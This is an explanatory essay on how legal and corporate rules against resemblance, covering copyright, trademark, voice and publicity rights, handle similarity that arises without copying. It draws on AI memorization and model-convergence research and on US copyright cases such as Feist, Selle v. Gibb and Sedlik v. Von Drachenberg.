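# Rules Against Resemblance When Similarity Can Arise Without Copying

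## What a rule against resemblance has to say

A resemblance rule forbids an output because it is too similar to something else. The output may be a song, a picture, a logo or a voice. The thing it must not resemble, called the reference, may be an earlier work, a brand, a person or an artist's style. Copyright law, trademark law and the laws on personal identity contain such rules, and companies that run AI systems write more of them for their own products. These rules are hard to draft because similarity does not prove copying. Two people can write the same tune independently, and the resemblance may still do harm.

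Take an invented case. A company wants a synthetic voice that reads news summaries aloud. It hires an actor, records the actor with full consent, and builds the voice from those recordings and nothing else. When the product comes out, listeners take the voice for a well-known broadcaster. Nobody at the company used her recordings or had her in mind. All the same, people now believe that she works for a software firm, and a publisher who would have paid her to narrate an audiobook may decide that the synthetic version is close enough. (A real dispute has a similar outline: David Greene, a former NPR host, finds a voice in Google's NotebookLM uncannily like his own, while Google attributes it to a paid actor, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported, and a California judge has let his suit go on, according to Coats (2026), in *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court*.)

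Synthetic voices of this kind come from generative models, which are programs that produce new text, images or sound. Developers build a model by fitting it to a large collection of examples, called the training data, and users give it an instruction, called the prompt. In *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, Cohen (2025) writes p for the model that a training algorithm produces from a dataset D, which is a list of works, and p(y | x) for the probability that the model produces the output y on the prompt x. The model draws each output at random from a range of possibilities, so the same prompt can yield something harmless on one try and a near copy of somebody's work on the next.

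### Rules about inputs and rules about outputs

Two rules might govern the company. "Do not use her recordings" is an input-based rule, since it concerns what went into making the output. "Do not sound like her" is an output-based rule, since it concerns the output itself, however it was made. The company has followed the first rule but broken the second.

If the company had instead mixed her shows with those of a thousand other speakers and produced a voice that nobody recognizes, it would have broken the ban on using her recordings but not the rule against resemblance.

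American law has rules of both types. Copyright in a sound recording is input-based. Under the U.S. Code's *Scope of exclusive rights in sound recordings*, the owner controls copies that "recapture the actual sounds fixed in the recording", but anyone may record other sounds, even ones that "imitate or simulate" the originals. The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, recently restated that limit (Entertainment Law & Finance, 2025). Tennessee's 2024 ELVIS Act is based on resemblance instead. It defines a "voice" as a sound "readily identifiable and attributable to a particular individual", whether it contains the actual voice or a simulation (AGORA, *ELVIS Act (Tennessee)*, 2024). A defendant in the company's position could still argue that a voice built from a different person is not a "simulation" of the broadcaster's, and the definition does not clearly rule that out.

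A song can fall under both. *Generative AI and Copyright Infringement* (2026) gives the example of a synthetic Billie Eilish singing Taylor Swift's lyrics. Swift's label has no claim over her recording, because the new song uses no sounds from it, but the songwriter may sue over the composition, and Eilish may have a claim under state law for the use of her voice.

Which type is better depends on who has to check. An input-based rule is easy for a company to obey because it can know what is in its own files, but it is hard for an outsider to police because the broadcaster can hear the product but cannot search the company's servers. It also leaves her without a remedy in the invented case, where she is harmed even though the files show no copying. Under an output-based rule, she needs only the finished voice and some listeners. But the company can then break the rule in good faith, and the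 rule also hurts the actor, who naturally speaks like the broadcaster and would come close to being banned from selling their own voice.

With generative models, a rule could also target the model itself, rather than its inputs or outputs. A determined user can extract training material from some models, and courts may have to decide whether such a model is a copy of the work. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) proposes a functional test, under which a model contains a work only if someone can extract it with relatively little effort. It also argues that the law would do better to look at whether the model generates infringing output.

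### Copyright, trademark, publicity and specifications

Copyright gives the author of an original work exclusive rights to reproduce, distribute, adapt, display and perform it. It covers expression but not ideas. In Cohen's example, it can protect a cookbook's text and pictures but not the method of cooking a dish. It also doesn't cover a voice as such, according to ComplexDiscovery's summary of a U.S. Copyright Office report, so the broadcaster would have to rely on some other law.

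A trademark is a name, logo or other sign that buyers use to recognize who stands behind a product. Trademark law forbids signs that would probably confuse buyers about who that is. The right of publicity is a person's right to control the commercial use of their identity, such as their name or likeness and, in many places, their voice. In the United States, this right comes largely from state law. Jenner & Block's *U.S. Copyright Office Issues “Digital Replica” Report Finding Urgent Need* says its contours "differ considerably from state to state".

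In AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, a specification states what a system must and must not do, either formally or in ordinary language. Engineers and companies write these specifications. A company that instructs its image model not to imitate living artists has put a resemblance rule into a specification. It faces the same drafting questions as a legislature, usually without a court to fill the gaps later.

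### The five parts

A resemblance rule has to specify five things: the reference, the similarity measure, the threshold, the observer, and whether there is a causal condition. Drafters often leave one or more unspecified.

Drafters have to specify what "her voice" refers to, since it could mean her voice on air or at home, today or thirty years ago. They also have to decide whose voices count. The ELVIS Act gives the right to every individual, and the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that reached the Senate calendar in June, would do the same for the whole country and extend the right past death. When so many voices are protected, almost any natural-sounding voice is probably close to somebody's, and the rule's effect then depends largely on how much similarity it allows.

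The similarity measure is the procedure, human or mechanical, for judging how alike an output and a reference are. For a voice, it might be the share of listeners who name the broadcaster, or a distance that software computes between two recordings. These measures can give different results, because software may score pitch and timbre while listeners go by her pauses and her laugh. Copyright usually relies on a holistic human comparison, and *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) warns that no simple formula can replace it across different works and genres.

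The threshold is the degree of similarity at which an output breaks the rule. The NO FAKES bill sets its threshold in words, requiring a digital replica to be "highly realistic" and "readily identifiable" as the individual. A numerical threshold can be based on how similar independent works normally are. *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) tested this approach on two image models. It compared 2,500 images from each model with 2,500 human artworks and flagged an image only if its similarity to its closest match exceeded 99% of the similarities between independent human works. The few flags were false matches, meaning pairs that a detector reports as similar although nobody has broken the rule. Five images, for instance, matched a religious scene by Correggio on warm colors and painterly texture but shared neither its subject nor its composition. Even a strict cutoff can flag the wrong images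 if the similarity measure responds to the wrong features.

A rule must also specify whose judgment of similarity counts. Copyright law uses an "ordinary observer", while trademark law looks to buyers. In a case about a voice, choosing devoted listeners rather than the general public could change the outcome. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024) pointed out that the ELVIS Act does not specify how a court would determine that a clip is readily identifiable, so judges must choose both the measure of similarity and the observer.

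Copyright has a causal condition, meaning that the similarity must result from copying the reference. The definitions in the ELVIS Act and the NO FAKES bill do not require that anyone used the person's recordings. Both texts do make liability depend on knowledge or, for some online services, on notice, but that is a separate requirement. A company that has not copied the broadcaster may well know, once it receives a letter from her lawyer, that its voice passes for hers.

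### The general form

The parts fit into one formula. Write C for the set of protected references, c for any one of them, y for the output, sim(y, c) for the score that the similarity measure gives the pair, and t for the threshold. Then:

> The rule forbids y if some c in C has sim(y, c) ≥ t and, where the rule includes a causal condition, y derives from c.

The notation has no separate symbol for the observer because sim already depends on who is listening. Cohen's model of copyright has nearly the same structure. In it, SubSim(c) is the set of all works substantially similar to c, which in the notation above is every y with sim(y, c) ≥ t. The model also requires access, meaning a reasonable opportunity to have seen or heard the earlier work. Cohen never computes SubSim, but one can take it to represent the opinion of a typical judge or jury.

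Now put the invented case through the formula. Let sim be the share of a listening panel that names the broadcaster on hearing the synthetic voice, and let t be one half. Suppose that 80 out of 100 regular listeners to her show name her. Without a causal condition that is enough: 0.8 is above 0.5, her voice is in C, and the rule forbids the output. The actor's recordings do not come into it. (A panel from the general public might produce only 15 names out of 100, in which case the same rule would allow the same voice. A number for t means little until someone has chosen the panel.)

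With the causal condition, the score is still 0.8, but the voice derives from the actor, not from her, so the rule does not forbid it for resembling her. Copyright treats coincidental similarity between works the same way. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) quotes the Supreme Court's 1991 example of two poets who know nothing of each other but write identical poems, both of which count as original.

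The actor's own voice is also protected, though. The output resembles that voice very closely and derives from it, so the formula, taken literally, forbids the company from using the voice it paid for. The formula has no exceptions. Real rules avoid this problem by exempting uses with consent, and they usually exempt other uses too, such as news reporting or parody.

The verdicts for the three versions of the case come out as follows.

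| How the company made the voice | "Do not use her recordings" | "Do not sound like her" | "Do not sound like her by copying her" |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the actor; listeners hear the broadcaster | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed |
| From her recordings; listeners hear the broadcaster | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| From her recordings and many others; listeners recognize nobody | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |

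In these versions, the rule with a causal condition is the narrowest of the three, because it forbids only what the other two both forbid. How narrow it is depends on what "derives from" means. Suppose the company auditioned forty actors, and the producer, who had wanted the broadcaster all along, picked the actor who sounded most like her. The company used none of the broadcaster's recordings to make the voice, but the likeness is no coincidence. The drafters would have to say whether a voice derives from hers only when her recordings are in the data, or also when the producer's memory of her voice guided the choice of actor.

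A rule can also keep the causal part and drop the similarity measure. In *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI*, Liang and Lu (2026) propose that an output infringes a work if the model could not have generated it without that work in its training data. They stress that an output can rely on a work without resembling it, or the reverse. A passage in the manner of Cormac McCarthy may depend on his novels without repeating any of their text, and an output may closely resemble a work that the model did not need.

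### Why the output alone does not settle it

Resemblance is a relation between the output and something outside it, which nobody can find by studying the output more closely. By contrast, containing a swear word is a property of the text, so anyone who has the text and a list of swear words can decide whether it breaks a rule against them.

The swear-word rule also needs a list, but that list is short and can be part of the rule. The set C in a resemblance rule may contain every work under copyright or every person's voice, and no complete list of either exists. C also changes as copyrights expire and new works appear, so an output can become lawful or unlawful without itself changing.

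Developers can at least compare outputs with the training data, which they hold. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023) notes that checking every output against every work in the training data takes an extremely large amount of computation. In the invented case, the check would miss the broadcaster, who is not in the training data, and find only the actor.

A causal condition makes the rule depend on a second outside fact, how the output was produced. Two identical sound files could come from different models, one built on the actor's recordings and the other on the broadcaster's shows. Under "do not sound like her by copying her", only the first is lawful. A judge would need the companies' records to tell which file was which.

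## How outputs come to resemble things nobody copied

Under a rule that applies only to resemblance caused by copying, someone has to decide whether copying occurred, and the resemblance itself is usually the first evidence. How strong that evidence is depends on how easily the same resemblance could have arisen without copying. Two people can very easily write the same five-note tune independently, but it is close to impossible for them to write the same page of ordinary prose.

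### Few possibilities and shared conventions

Some works resemble each other because there are few ways to make them. A major scale has seven different notes, so a five-note phrase can take 7⁵ = 16,807 forms if one ignores rhythm and octave. If 20,000 songs each open with such a phrase, at least two must open the same way, even if no composer has heard another's work. In practice, repeats appear among far fewer songs because composers favor some phrases over others. A twenty-note phrase has about 80 quadrillion forms, so a match at that length needs an explanation. A simple logo made of one letter of the alphabet, in one of ten colors, inside one of ten shapes, can take only 2,600 forms.

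Language offers more choice, but habit removes a lot of it. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, point out that people who complete the phrase "as busy as a" will often choose the same word. They can do this without copying each other.

The conventions of a genre narrow the choice further. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) describes an experiment in which language models were given the title and abstract of a research paper and wrote a paper from them. The longest word-for-word matches between these papers and the originals were entries from standard reference lists. Papers on the same topic often cite the same works, and the citation format determines how each entry is written.

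Writers also have their own conventions. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) compared reviews by the same human authors on different topics and found 58 exact matches. GPT-5.2 Pro and Grok 4.1 produced between 1 and 13 when told to imitate those authors, though Gemini 3 Pro came much closer to the originals than any other model. Anyone who treated exact matches as a sign of copying would therefore have had more reason to suspect the human authors than most of the models.

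### Why length and surprise matter

The counting argument for tunes also works for text. Suppose that someone searches a collection of N characters for a passage of L characters. Write h for the average surprise in the passage, measured in bits per character, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. An unrelated text has the passage at any given place with a probability of about 2^(−hL), so the expected number of chance matches is about

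> N × 2^(−hL)

Ten terabytes of plain text hold about 10¹³ characters, or 2⁴³. English prose carries very roughly one bit per character, and a formulaic text such as a list or a legal notice carries much less. With h = 1 for prose and h = 0.2 for formulaic text, the formula gives these numbers of chance matches:

| Length of the passage | Ordinary prose | Formulaic text |
|---|---|---|
| 30 characters | about 8,000 | about 140 billion |
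| 50 characters | 0.008 | about 9 billion |
| 100 characters | 0.000000000000000007 | about 8 million |

These numbers are rough, because real passages mix predictable stretches with surprising ones, and the predictable stretches cause most of the matches. A 2,000-character answer also has about 2,000 places where a match could begin. Even allowing for that, the odds of a chance match of 100 characters in ordinary prose are about one in 70 trillion. In formulaic text, a match of that length is almost no evidence of copying.

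In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) measured how often chatbots repeat existing text when nobody is trying to make them do so. They gave models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google 3,696 harmless prompts, such as requests for a travel blog or a tutorial, and searched ten terabytes of web pages for matching text. They counted only strings of at least 50 characters and made a deduction for anything already in the prompt. Depending on the model, such strings made up 7% to 15% of the models' output.

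Matches became rare as they got longer. Almost every answer contained a 30-character match, about 2.5% contained one of 100 characters, and about 0.01% contained one of 1,000. Chance can explain the 30-character matches, but it can explain the longer ones only if the text is formulaic. Some of it was, since six of the nine longest matches the team examined contained computer code, which programmers often write in set ways. But Claude 3 Opus also reproduced 1,170 characters of a Wikipedia article about black holes, which is memorization, the exact or near-exact reproduction of training material.

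Matches of 50 characters come from both causes. A Llama model wrote "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse", which anyone might write. Claude 3 Opus wrote "they had to be very careful not to let the German", which appears on only a handful of web pages. On average, the matched strings were more predictable than other strings of the same length, as the formula would suggest.

As a human baseline, Aerni and colleagues collected stories and explanations from Reddit and film reviews from IMDb, posted after the models' training data ended. In each group, at least half of the texts contained no 50-character match with the web. The reviews still averaged over 7% overlap, mostly because of plagiarism. Of the 135 reviews that overlapped the web by 80% or more, 101 copied older IMDb reviews and 21 copied reviews from other sites.

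The models repeated more than people writing for themselves. Part of the excess came from their training data. When the models wrote news articles about events that their data covered, the overlap was almost twice as high as for later events. Some overlap remained even for later events, and it may have come from the stock phrases of news writing.

These models date from 2024, and developers have since tried to reduce such overlap through training. *ParaPO* (2025) describes one method and measures its effect on creative writing. For one model, the overlap ratio for 11-word runs fell from 16.8 to 12.3, while the ratio for 5-word runs barely changed. This would be expected if most short matches are ordinary English that a model cannot avoid.

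### Fragments, quotations and near-duplicates

A long match in ordinary prose therefore points to the training data but does not show which document is responsible. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* by deleting text from the data and training again.

The researchers first trained a language model from scratch on 33.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of educational web pages. They then gave the model the first 25 tokens of every page and checked whether its most probable continuation exactly matched the next 25. They deleted each 50-token passage that the model had completed exactly from the training data, trained a new model of the same size from scratch on what remained, and gave it the same prompts.

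They did this with four filters, on models with about 350 million to 2.8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The weakest filter deleted only exact copies of listed passages. The other three deleted any 50-token stretch that shared a run of 20, 10 or 5 tokens with a listed passage. The exact filter removed about 0.05% of the data, and the 5-token filter removed almost a third. The last four columns show the share of listed passages that the new model still completed word for word.

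| Parameters | Passages on the list | Exact filter | 20-token filter | 10-token filter | 5-token filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 76,648 | 47.9% | 9.8% | 4.0% | 1.8% |
| 774 million | 116,270 | 40.1% | 9.2% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| 1.6 billion | 151,598 | 40.1% | 8.0% | 2.6% | 1.1% |
| 2.8 billion | 175,813 | 40.7% | 8.7% | 2.5% | 1.0% |

After exact filtering, the 1.6-billion-parameter model could still recite about 60,000 passages that did not appear verbatim in its training data. Liu and colleagues picked a few of these passages at random and found near-duplicates of every one in the data. One passage quoted the Sixth Amendment to the U.S. Constitution, and other pages quoted the same sentence with an ellipsis or with "where in" for "wherein". Another was an advertisement for custom essays that appeared on many pages with only the essay topic changed. The exact filter did not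 remove these variants, and the model could reconstruct the original passages from them.

The stricter filters removed most of the variants, along with the shorter overlaps. The surviving text mainly continued patterns, such as the alphabet, the ten times table or a list of dates in December. A model can continue "10 x 3 =" without having seen a particular page. As a check, the team gave the surviving passages to two models trained on different data. These models completed a larger share of the passages as the filter got stricter.

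In a second experiment, researchers tested whether someone could make a model recite a text without ever showing it a matching run of tokens. They chose three recent texts of about 1,000 characters each that the models were very unlikely to have seen: part of a New York Times article on the sprinter Noah Lyles, a post by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, and part of a Google blog post about a quantum chip. They made up to 2,000 damaged copies of each text and briefly trained existing models of 0.5 billion to 9 billion parameters on those copies.

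The results depended on the type of damage. Cutting the text into short chunks and surrounding them with random tokens mostly failed. Replacing tokens at regular or random positions worked very well, and even the smallest model recited its target exactly after training on copies in which about half of the tokens were random. Randomly switching letters between upper and lower case also generally worked, because the software that splits text into tokens treats "string" and "stRing" differently. Larger models usually did better.

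This is not independent creation, which means making something similar without drawing on the original, because a developer needs the text to make damaged copies of it. The experiment shows how easily a developer could pass a test that checks only for matching runs, though Liu and colleagues say they did not manage to do the same with natural data.

The 40% is a share of the passages that the first model could already recite, so it does not measure how often long matches are coincidences. Those passages all came from the openings of web pages, where titles and templates are common. The surviving passages either had closely similar text in the training data or were easy to predict. The team found no case of a model inventing a distinctive passage that happened to match a deleted one.

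The experiment does show that a model's ability to recite a text doesn't prove the developer trained on a particular document containing it. Suppose a newspaper article has been quoted on hundreds of other sites. A developer could truthfully say it excluded the newspaper's own site, and its model might still recite the article's best-known paragraph. Whether that breaks a ban on "using the article" depends on whether the ban covers quotations.

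### Prompts that carry the reference

The reference can also come from the user's prompt. In the invented case of the synthetic voice, a user might upload a clip of the broadcaster and ask for something similar, or describe her pauses and her laugh. The user would then have drawn on her voice, even though the company's training data still contained nothing of hers.

In *AI system behavior on images involving personal data and IP rights*, Muzychuk, Vysotska and colleagues uploaded nine registered EU trademarks, all showing people, to four image generators. They used two prompts, one asking for a slightly modified redrawing and the other for "a different image" inspired by the upload. They then used a program called CLIP to turn each picture into a list of numbers, and scored how closely the trademark's list matched the output's, with 1 meaning full agreement.

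The second prompt raised the average score on two of the four services, from 0.73 to 0.81 at OpenAI and from 0.43 to 0.46 at Pixlr, though one would expect it to lower scores. The average fell from 0.81 to 0.76 at Artlist and from 0.82 to 0.80 at OpenArt. With only 71 images, these differences may not mean much. CLIP scores also reflect subject matter, so two unrelated drawings of a smiling child might score fairly high. Still, users who ask for something different have little assurance of getting it.

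A prompt that describes a written work seldom leads a model to reproduce its wording. *StoryScope* (2026) worked backwards from human stories, many of which were probably on the public web, to prompts that might have produced them, and had models write new stories from those prompts. It flagged 169 of 10,139 prompts (1.67%) for outputs that shared long runs of words with the original, beyond what unrelated human stories share. Similarly, for the models that wrote research papers from a title and an abstract, *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* reports almost no shared runs of 13 words outside the abstract, although some of the original papers were probably in the models' training data.

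A resemblance rule can cover more than wording. A story written from a summary of another story will share that story's plot because the prompt specified it.

### Models that converge

Separately built models can also resemble each other. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected about 26,000 open-ended questions that people had asked a chatbot and selected 100. They tested more than 70 language models and report on 25 in detail. Each model answered each question 50 times, with settings that allow a good deal of randomness. The team then turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and compared the lists.

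Answers from different models had an average similarity of between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair of models. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, which come from different companies in different countries, reached 0.81. When asked to describe a line of phone cases, both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two Qwen models gave exactly the same motto for a page about success and wealth: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." (That match is less surprising, since the two models belong to one family.)

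Jiang and colleagues don't establish the cause, but they suggest that developers may use the same data sources, or that text written by some models may have entered the training data of others. In the second case the models are not really independent, and a shared phrase could be an indirect copy.

A figure of 0.8 needs a comparison. Jiang and colleagues mention that answers to different questions score only 0.1 to 0.2, but Schaeffer and colleagues object that any two sensible answers to the same question would score higher. They reanalyzed part of the original data, comparing pairs of answers that address the same question with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The typical pair scored 0.70 to 0.72, about the same as the low end of the range for different models, and between 20% and 32% of the pairs scored above 0.8. In the original study, pairs of answers to the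 same question scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains.

The reanalysis also found that the river appears in 90% of the models' metaphors for time. This may have more to do with how common the metaphor is than with the models, because people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison but gave up because they suspected that most of the submissions came from AI.

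In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) compared people and models on simpler tasks, giving standard creativity tests to 102 people and seven models from seven companies. One test asks for unusual uses of an everyday object, such as a fork or a pair of pants. On a scale where 0 means identical answers, two people's answers differed by 0.74 on average and two models' by 0.46. Individually, the models scored about as well as the people on originality, but their original ideas tended to be the same. The gap narrowed when only one-word answers counted (0.85 for people and 0.71 for models), so some of it came from phrasing.

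Models' outputs can resemble each other without resembling human work. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026) compared the works that models and human authors cite on the same topics. The models' choices overlapped with the human ones about as often as expected by chance, but overlapped with each other about twice as often. A company that checks its model's slogans only against human slogans could therefore miss the most likely match, a slogan that another company's model wrote.

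Image models provide the clearest example of convergence because researchers can control exactly which pictures each model is trained on. A diffusion model makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (2023), Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues trained two such models on non-overlapping sets of 100,000 face photographs. Starting from the same noise, the two models produced nearly identical faces that did not resemble any photograph in either training set. When trained on 100 photographs or fewer, each model reproduced its own training pictures.

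The models seem to agree because large random samples of faces have nearly the same statistics. Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, show that a simple formula using only the average image and the way pixels vary together predicts much of the generated picture. When they divided the photographs so that these statistics differed between the two sets, the models agreed much less. The models also agree more on overall structure than on detail. *Diffusion models under low-noise regime* (2025) reports that two models trained on separate sets of faces produce different results when they clean up a picture that has only a little noise.

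Two strangers using different image services, however, are unlikely to get matching pictures this way. Many diffusion programs add fresh noise at every step, and in the original experiment both models received the same noise. Emmerling, Günther and Kappel (2026) varied the added noise in *The role of injected noise in diffusion model generalization*. The average similarity between pictures was 0.91 when the added noise was the same, even across models and starting points, and 0.02 when it was different.

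## Copyright, where similarity counts only if it came from copying

In a copyright case, American courts first ask whether the defendant copied from the plaintiff's work at all, which lawyers call copying in fact. If so, they ask whether the works are substantially similar, meaning that the defendant took enough protected expression for the copying to be unlawful. Judge Jerome Frank set out this two-step test in *Arnstein v. Porter* (1946), after the songwriter Ira Arnstein accused Cole Porter of copying his music in several hits. Courts still apply it, as Balganesh notes in *The Questionable Origins of the Copyright Infringement Analysis* (2016).

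### Identical works that are both lawful

Copyright infringement requires copying in fact, and judges have reasoned that this holds even when two works are identical. In *Sheldon et al. v. Metro-Goldwyn Pictures Corporation et al* (1936), Judge Learned Hand imagined a man who had never known Keats's "Ode on a Grecian Urn" but "by some magic" composed it again. Hand concluded that this man would be an author and could copyright the poem. Other people could not copy his version, although they could still copy Keats's. Since the two poems have the same words, a printer's liability would depend entirely on which one the printer had copied.

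The earlier example of two poets with identical poems comes from the Supreme Court's *Feist Publications, Inc. v. Rural Telephone Service Co., Inc.* (1991), which cites Hand's opinion. The Court explained that a work is original if its author created it independently and with a minimal degree of creativity, even if it is not new. The second poet therefore is not liable and also gets his own copyright.

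In *Feist*, by contrast, copying was certain. Rural, a telephone company in Kansas, had put fictitious listings in its directory to catch copiers. Feist published a larger directory with 46,878 listings, of which 1,309 were identical to Rural's. Four of those were fictitious, so Feist could not have found them by independent research. Feist still won, because names and telephone numbers are facts and the Supreme Court found nothing original in arranging them alphabetically.

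### Inferring copying from access and similarity

Plaintiffs rarely have clear evidence of copying, so they usually have to prove it indirectly, by showing that the defendant had access to the earlier work and that the two works share features that copying would explain. The defendant can answer that the shared features are a coincidence or that both works took them from a common source. Cronin describes a case in which both songs seemed to draw on Dvořák's "Humoresque", which anyone may use. The plaintiff lost that case, and also had little evidence of access, since nobody had distributed printed copies of the earlier song in the United States.

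Access and similarity work together, and a rule of probability shows how:

> odds of copying after the comparison = odds before it × P(similarity \| copied) ÷ P(similarity \| independent)

Suppose, with invented figures, that half of all songs copied from the plaintiff's would be as similar to it as the disputed song is, but only one in a million independently written songs would be. Similarity this close then multiplies the odds of copying by 500,000 (one half divided by one millionth). If the defendant had the plaintiff's demo tape, and one in a hundred people with the tape would copy it, the odds of copying rise from 1:99 to about 5,000:1. But if the plaintiff's song was never released, and the defendant is one of the world's many songwriters, the odds may start at only 1:10,000,000. The same similarity then raises them to 1:20, so copying is still unlikely.

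Real cases lack the one-in-a-million figure. Music experts often testify that two songs are too alike for coincidence. *Of Bass Notes and Base Rates* (Buccafusco and Tushnet, 2023) calls this argument "mathematically illiterate" because it assumes that experts can estimate how often independently written songs are that similar, when they have no evidence for such an estimate.

Courts disagree about how far similarity can make up for missing proof of access. According to *Judging Similarity* (Balganesh, Manta and Wilkinson-Ryan, 2014), some courts infer access when two works are "strikingly similar". The Seventh Circuit required more than that in *Selle v. Gibb* (1984). Ronald Selle, a Chicago-area musician, said that the Bee Gees had taken "How Deep Is Your Love" from his song "Let It End". He had performed his song two or three times locally and sent it to eleven publishers. Eight returned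 it and three never replied. A music professor testified that 24 of the 34 notes in Selle's first eight bars matched notes in the Bee Gees' song, and that the two songs could not have been written independently.

The jury believed Selle, but the trial judge set the verdict aside and the appeals court agreed. It required some evidence, beyond the songs themselves, of a reasonable possibility that the Bee Gees had come across "Let It End". The Bee Gees had witnesses and a work tape from the French studio where they wrote their song, and the professor had not ruled out a common source. The same court later relaxed this approach in *Ty v. GMA Accessories* (1997), a case about two bean-filled toy pigs. The pigs looked like each other but not like real pigs. A common source in nature was therefore unlikely, and the similarity was strong evidence of access as well as copying.

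Where access is easy to prove, a defendant can lose even if he copied without knowing it. In *Bright Tunes v. Harrisongs* (1976), the owner of "He's So Fine", a number one hit for the Chiffons in 1963, sued George Harrison over "My Sweet Lord". Both songs repeat one short motif and then another, and both add the same grace note at the same point. Each motif is ordinary, but the judge found the combination highly unusual. He did not think Harrison had used the earlier song deliberately, but concluded that Harrison had remembered it subconsciously, and held that subconscious copying is still infringement.

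For decades, some courts also used the "inverse ratio rule", under which a plaintiff with strong proof of access could show less similarity. Balganesh's *Proving Copying* traces how the rule spread and how the Ninth Circuit abandoned it in *Skidmore v. Led Zeppelin* (2020), a dispute over "Stairway to Heaven". The judges pointed out that streaming services have made access trivial to prove for almost any released song, and that the rule gave the most popular works extra protection.

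In a study of copyright decisions, Asay (2023) found that courts rarely rely on experts or compare the works when deciding whether copying occurred, although judges and scholars often say that courts do.

### Tests for substantial similarity

Once the plaintiff proves copying, the court must still decide whether the defendant took too much protected expression. *Arnstein* left this to ordinary listeners. The jury asks whether the defendant took so much of what pleases those listeners that he wrongfully appropriated something belonging to the plaintiff. Experts may help show that copying occurred, but may not help with this comparison.

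The Ninth Circuit, which covers California and hears many entertainment cases, requires a plaintiff to pass two tests. The extrinsic test compares the works' objective features after removing whatever copyright does not protect. The intrinsic test is whether an ordinary person would find the works similar in their "total concept and feel".

A third approach comes from the software case *Computer Associates v. Altai* (1992), in which the Second Circuit divided the analysis into abstraction, filtration and comparison. The court describes a program at several levels, from general purpose down to individual lines of code. At each level it removes ideas, material in the public domain, and anything that efficiency or outside requirements dictate. Then it compares what is left. An Altai employee had copied about 30% of one program from his former employer's code. When Altai found out, it had other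 programmers rewrite that part without looking at the copied version. The remaining similarities were in elements removed by filtration, so the rewritten program did not infringe.

| Test | Who compares the works | What they compare | Can experts help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary observer | Usually a jury | The works as a whole | No |
| Extrinsic | A judge or jury | Objective features, after filtering | Yes |
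| Intrinsic | Usually a jury | "Total concept and feel" | No |
| Abstraction, filtration, comparison | A judge or jury | Protected expression left after filtering | Yes |

The Ninth Circuit's *Sedlik v. Von Drachenberg* (2026) shows how much depends on the choice of test. In 1989, Jeffrey Sedlik photographed the jazz musician Miles Davis holding a finger to his lips. Katherine Von Drachenberg, the tattoo artist known as Kat Von D, traced the photograph in 2017 and tattooed it on a friend's arm. Nobody disputed that she had copied it, and her shop advertised the tattoo as "100% exactly the same as the reference". A jury nevertheless found in 2024 that the two works were not substantially similar.

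In January 2026, three appeals judges upheld the verdict because they could not second-guess a jury's use of the intrinsic test. Two of them, Kim McLane Wardlaw and Anthony Johnstone, wrote separately that they would have found infringement if precedent had let them. Wardlaw objected that the Copyright Act expressly denies protection to concepts, while jurors applying the test compare "total concept and feel". She proposed dropping the test and focusing on separating protected from unprotected elements.

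Johnstone also objected that the procedure favors defendants. A defendant can end a case before trial by showing that the works fail the extrinsic test, but a plaintiff almost always has to face a jury. If the jury wrongly finds infringement, the defendant can appeal under the extrinsic test. A plaintiff who loses on the intrinsic test has no comparable remedy, and the Ninth Circuit has never reversed a verdict of no infringement under that test.

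Filtering out unprotected elements one by one can miss an original combination of them, which is why the court first spoke of "total concept and feel". In a 1970 case about greeting cards, most of the shared elements, such as common phrases, were free for anyone to use, so a judge who removed each of them would have had little left to compare. The appeals court found infringement because the defendant had taken the combination of text, artwork and lettering. Johnstone argues that "total concept and feel" originally referred to such combinations and became a question about jurors' impressions only after a 1990 decision moved all the objective analysis into the extrinsic test. A filter can handle the greeting cards if it treats original arrangements as protected, but someone still has to decide which arrangements are original.

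In June 2026, the Ninth Circuit vacated the panel's opinion and ordered a rehearing before a larger group of its judges. Sedlik's lawyer urged them to abandon the intrinsic test at a hearing in late September, according to Law360's *En Banc 9th Circ. Mulls Copyright Test Change In Tattoo Case*. The case was still undecided in early December. The scholar Goldman, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Tattoo Copyright Case Sparks Calls to Replace ‘Similarity’ Test*, does not know how to teach the existing tests and says "it's just all vibes".

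### How knowledge of copying affects judgments of similarity

The two-step test assumes that jurors can decide that a defendant copied and then ignore that finding when they compare the works. Balganesh and colleagues tested this assumption in two online experiments.

In the first, 152 people rated the similarity of eight pairs of images from 1 to 7. The researchers randomly assigned them to two groups, telling one that the creator of the later image had not known about the earlier one and the other that the creator had copied it. They told both groups to judge only the images. The average rating was 4.28 in the group told there was no copying and 4.61 in the group told there was, a difference that chance would produce less than 1% of the time.

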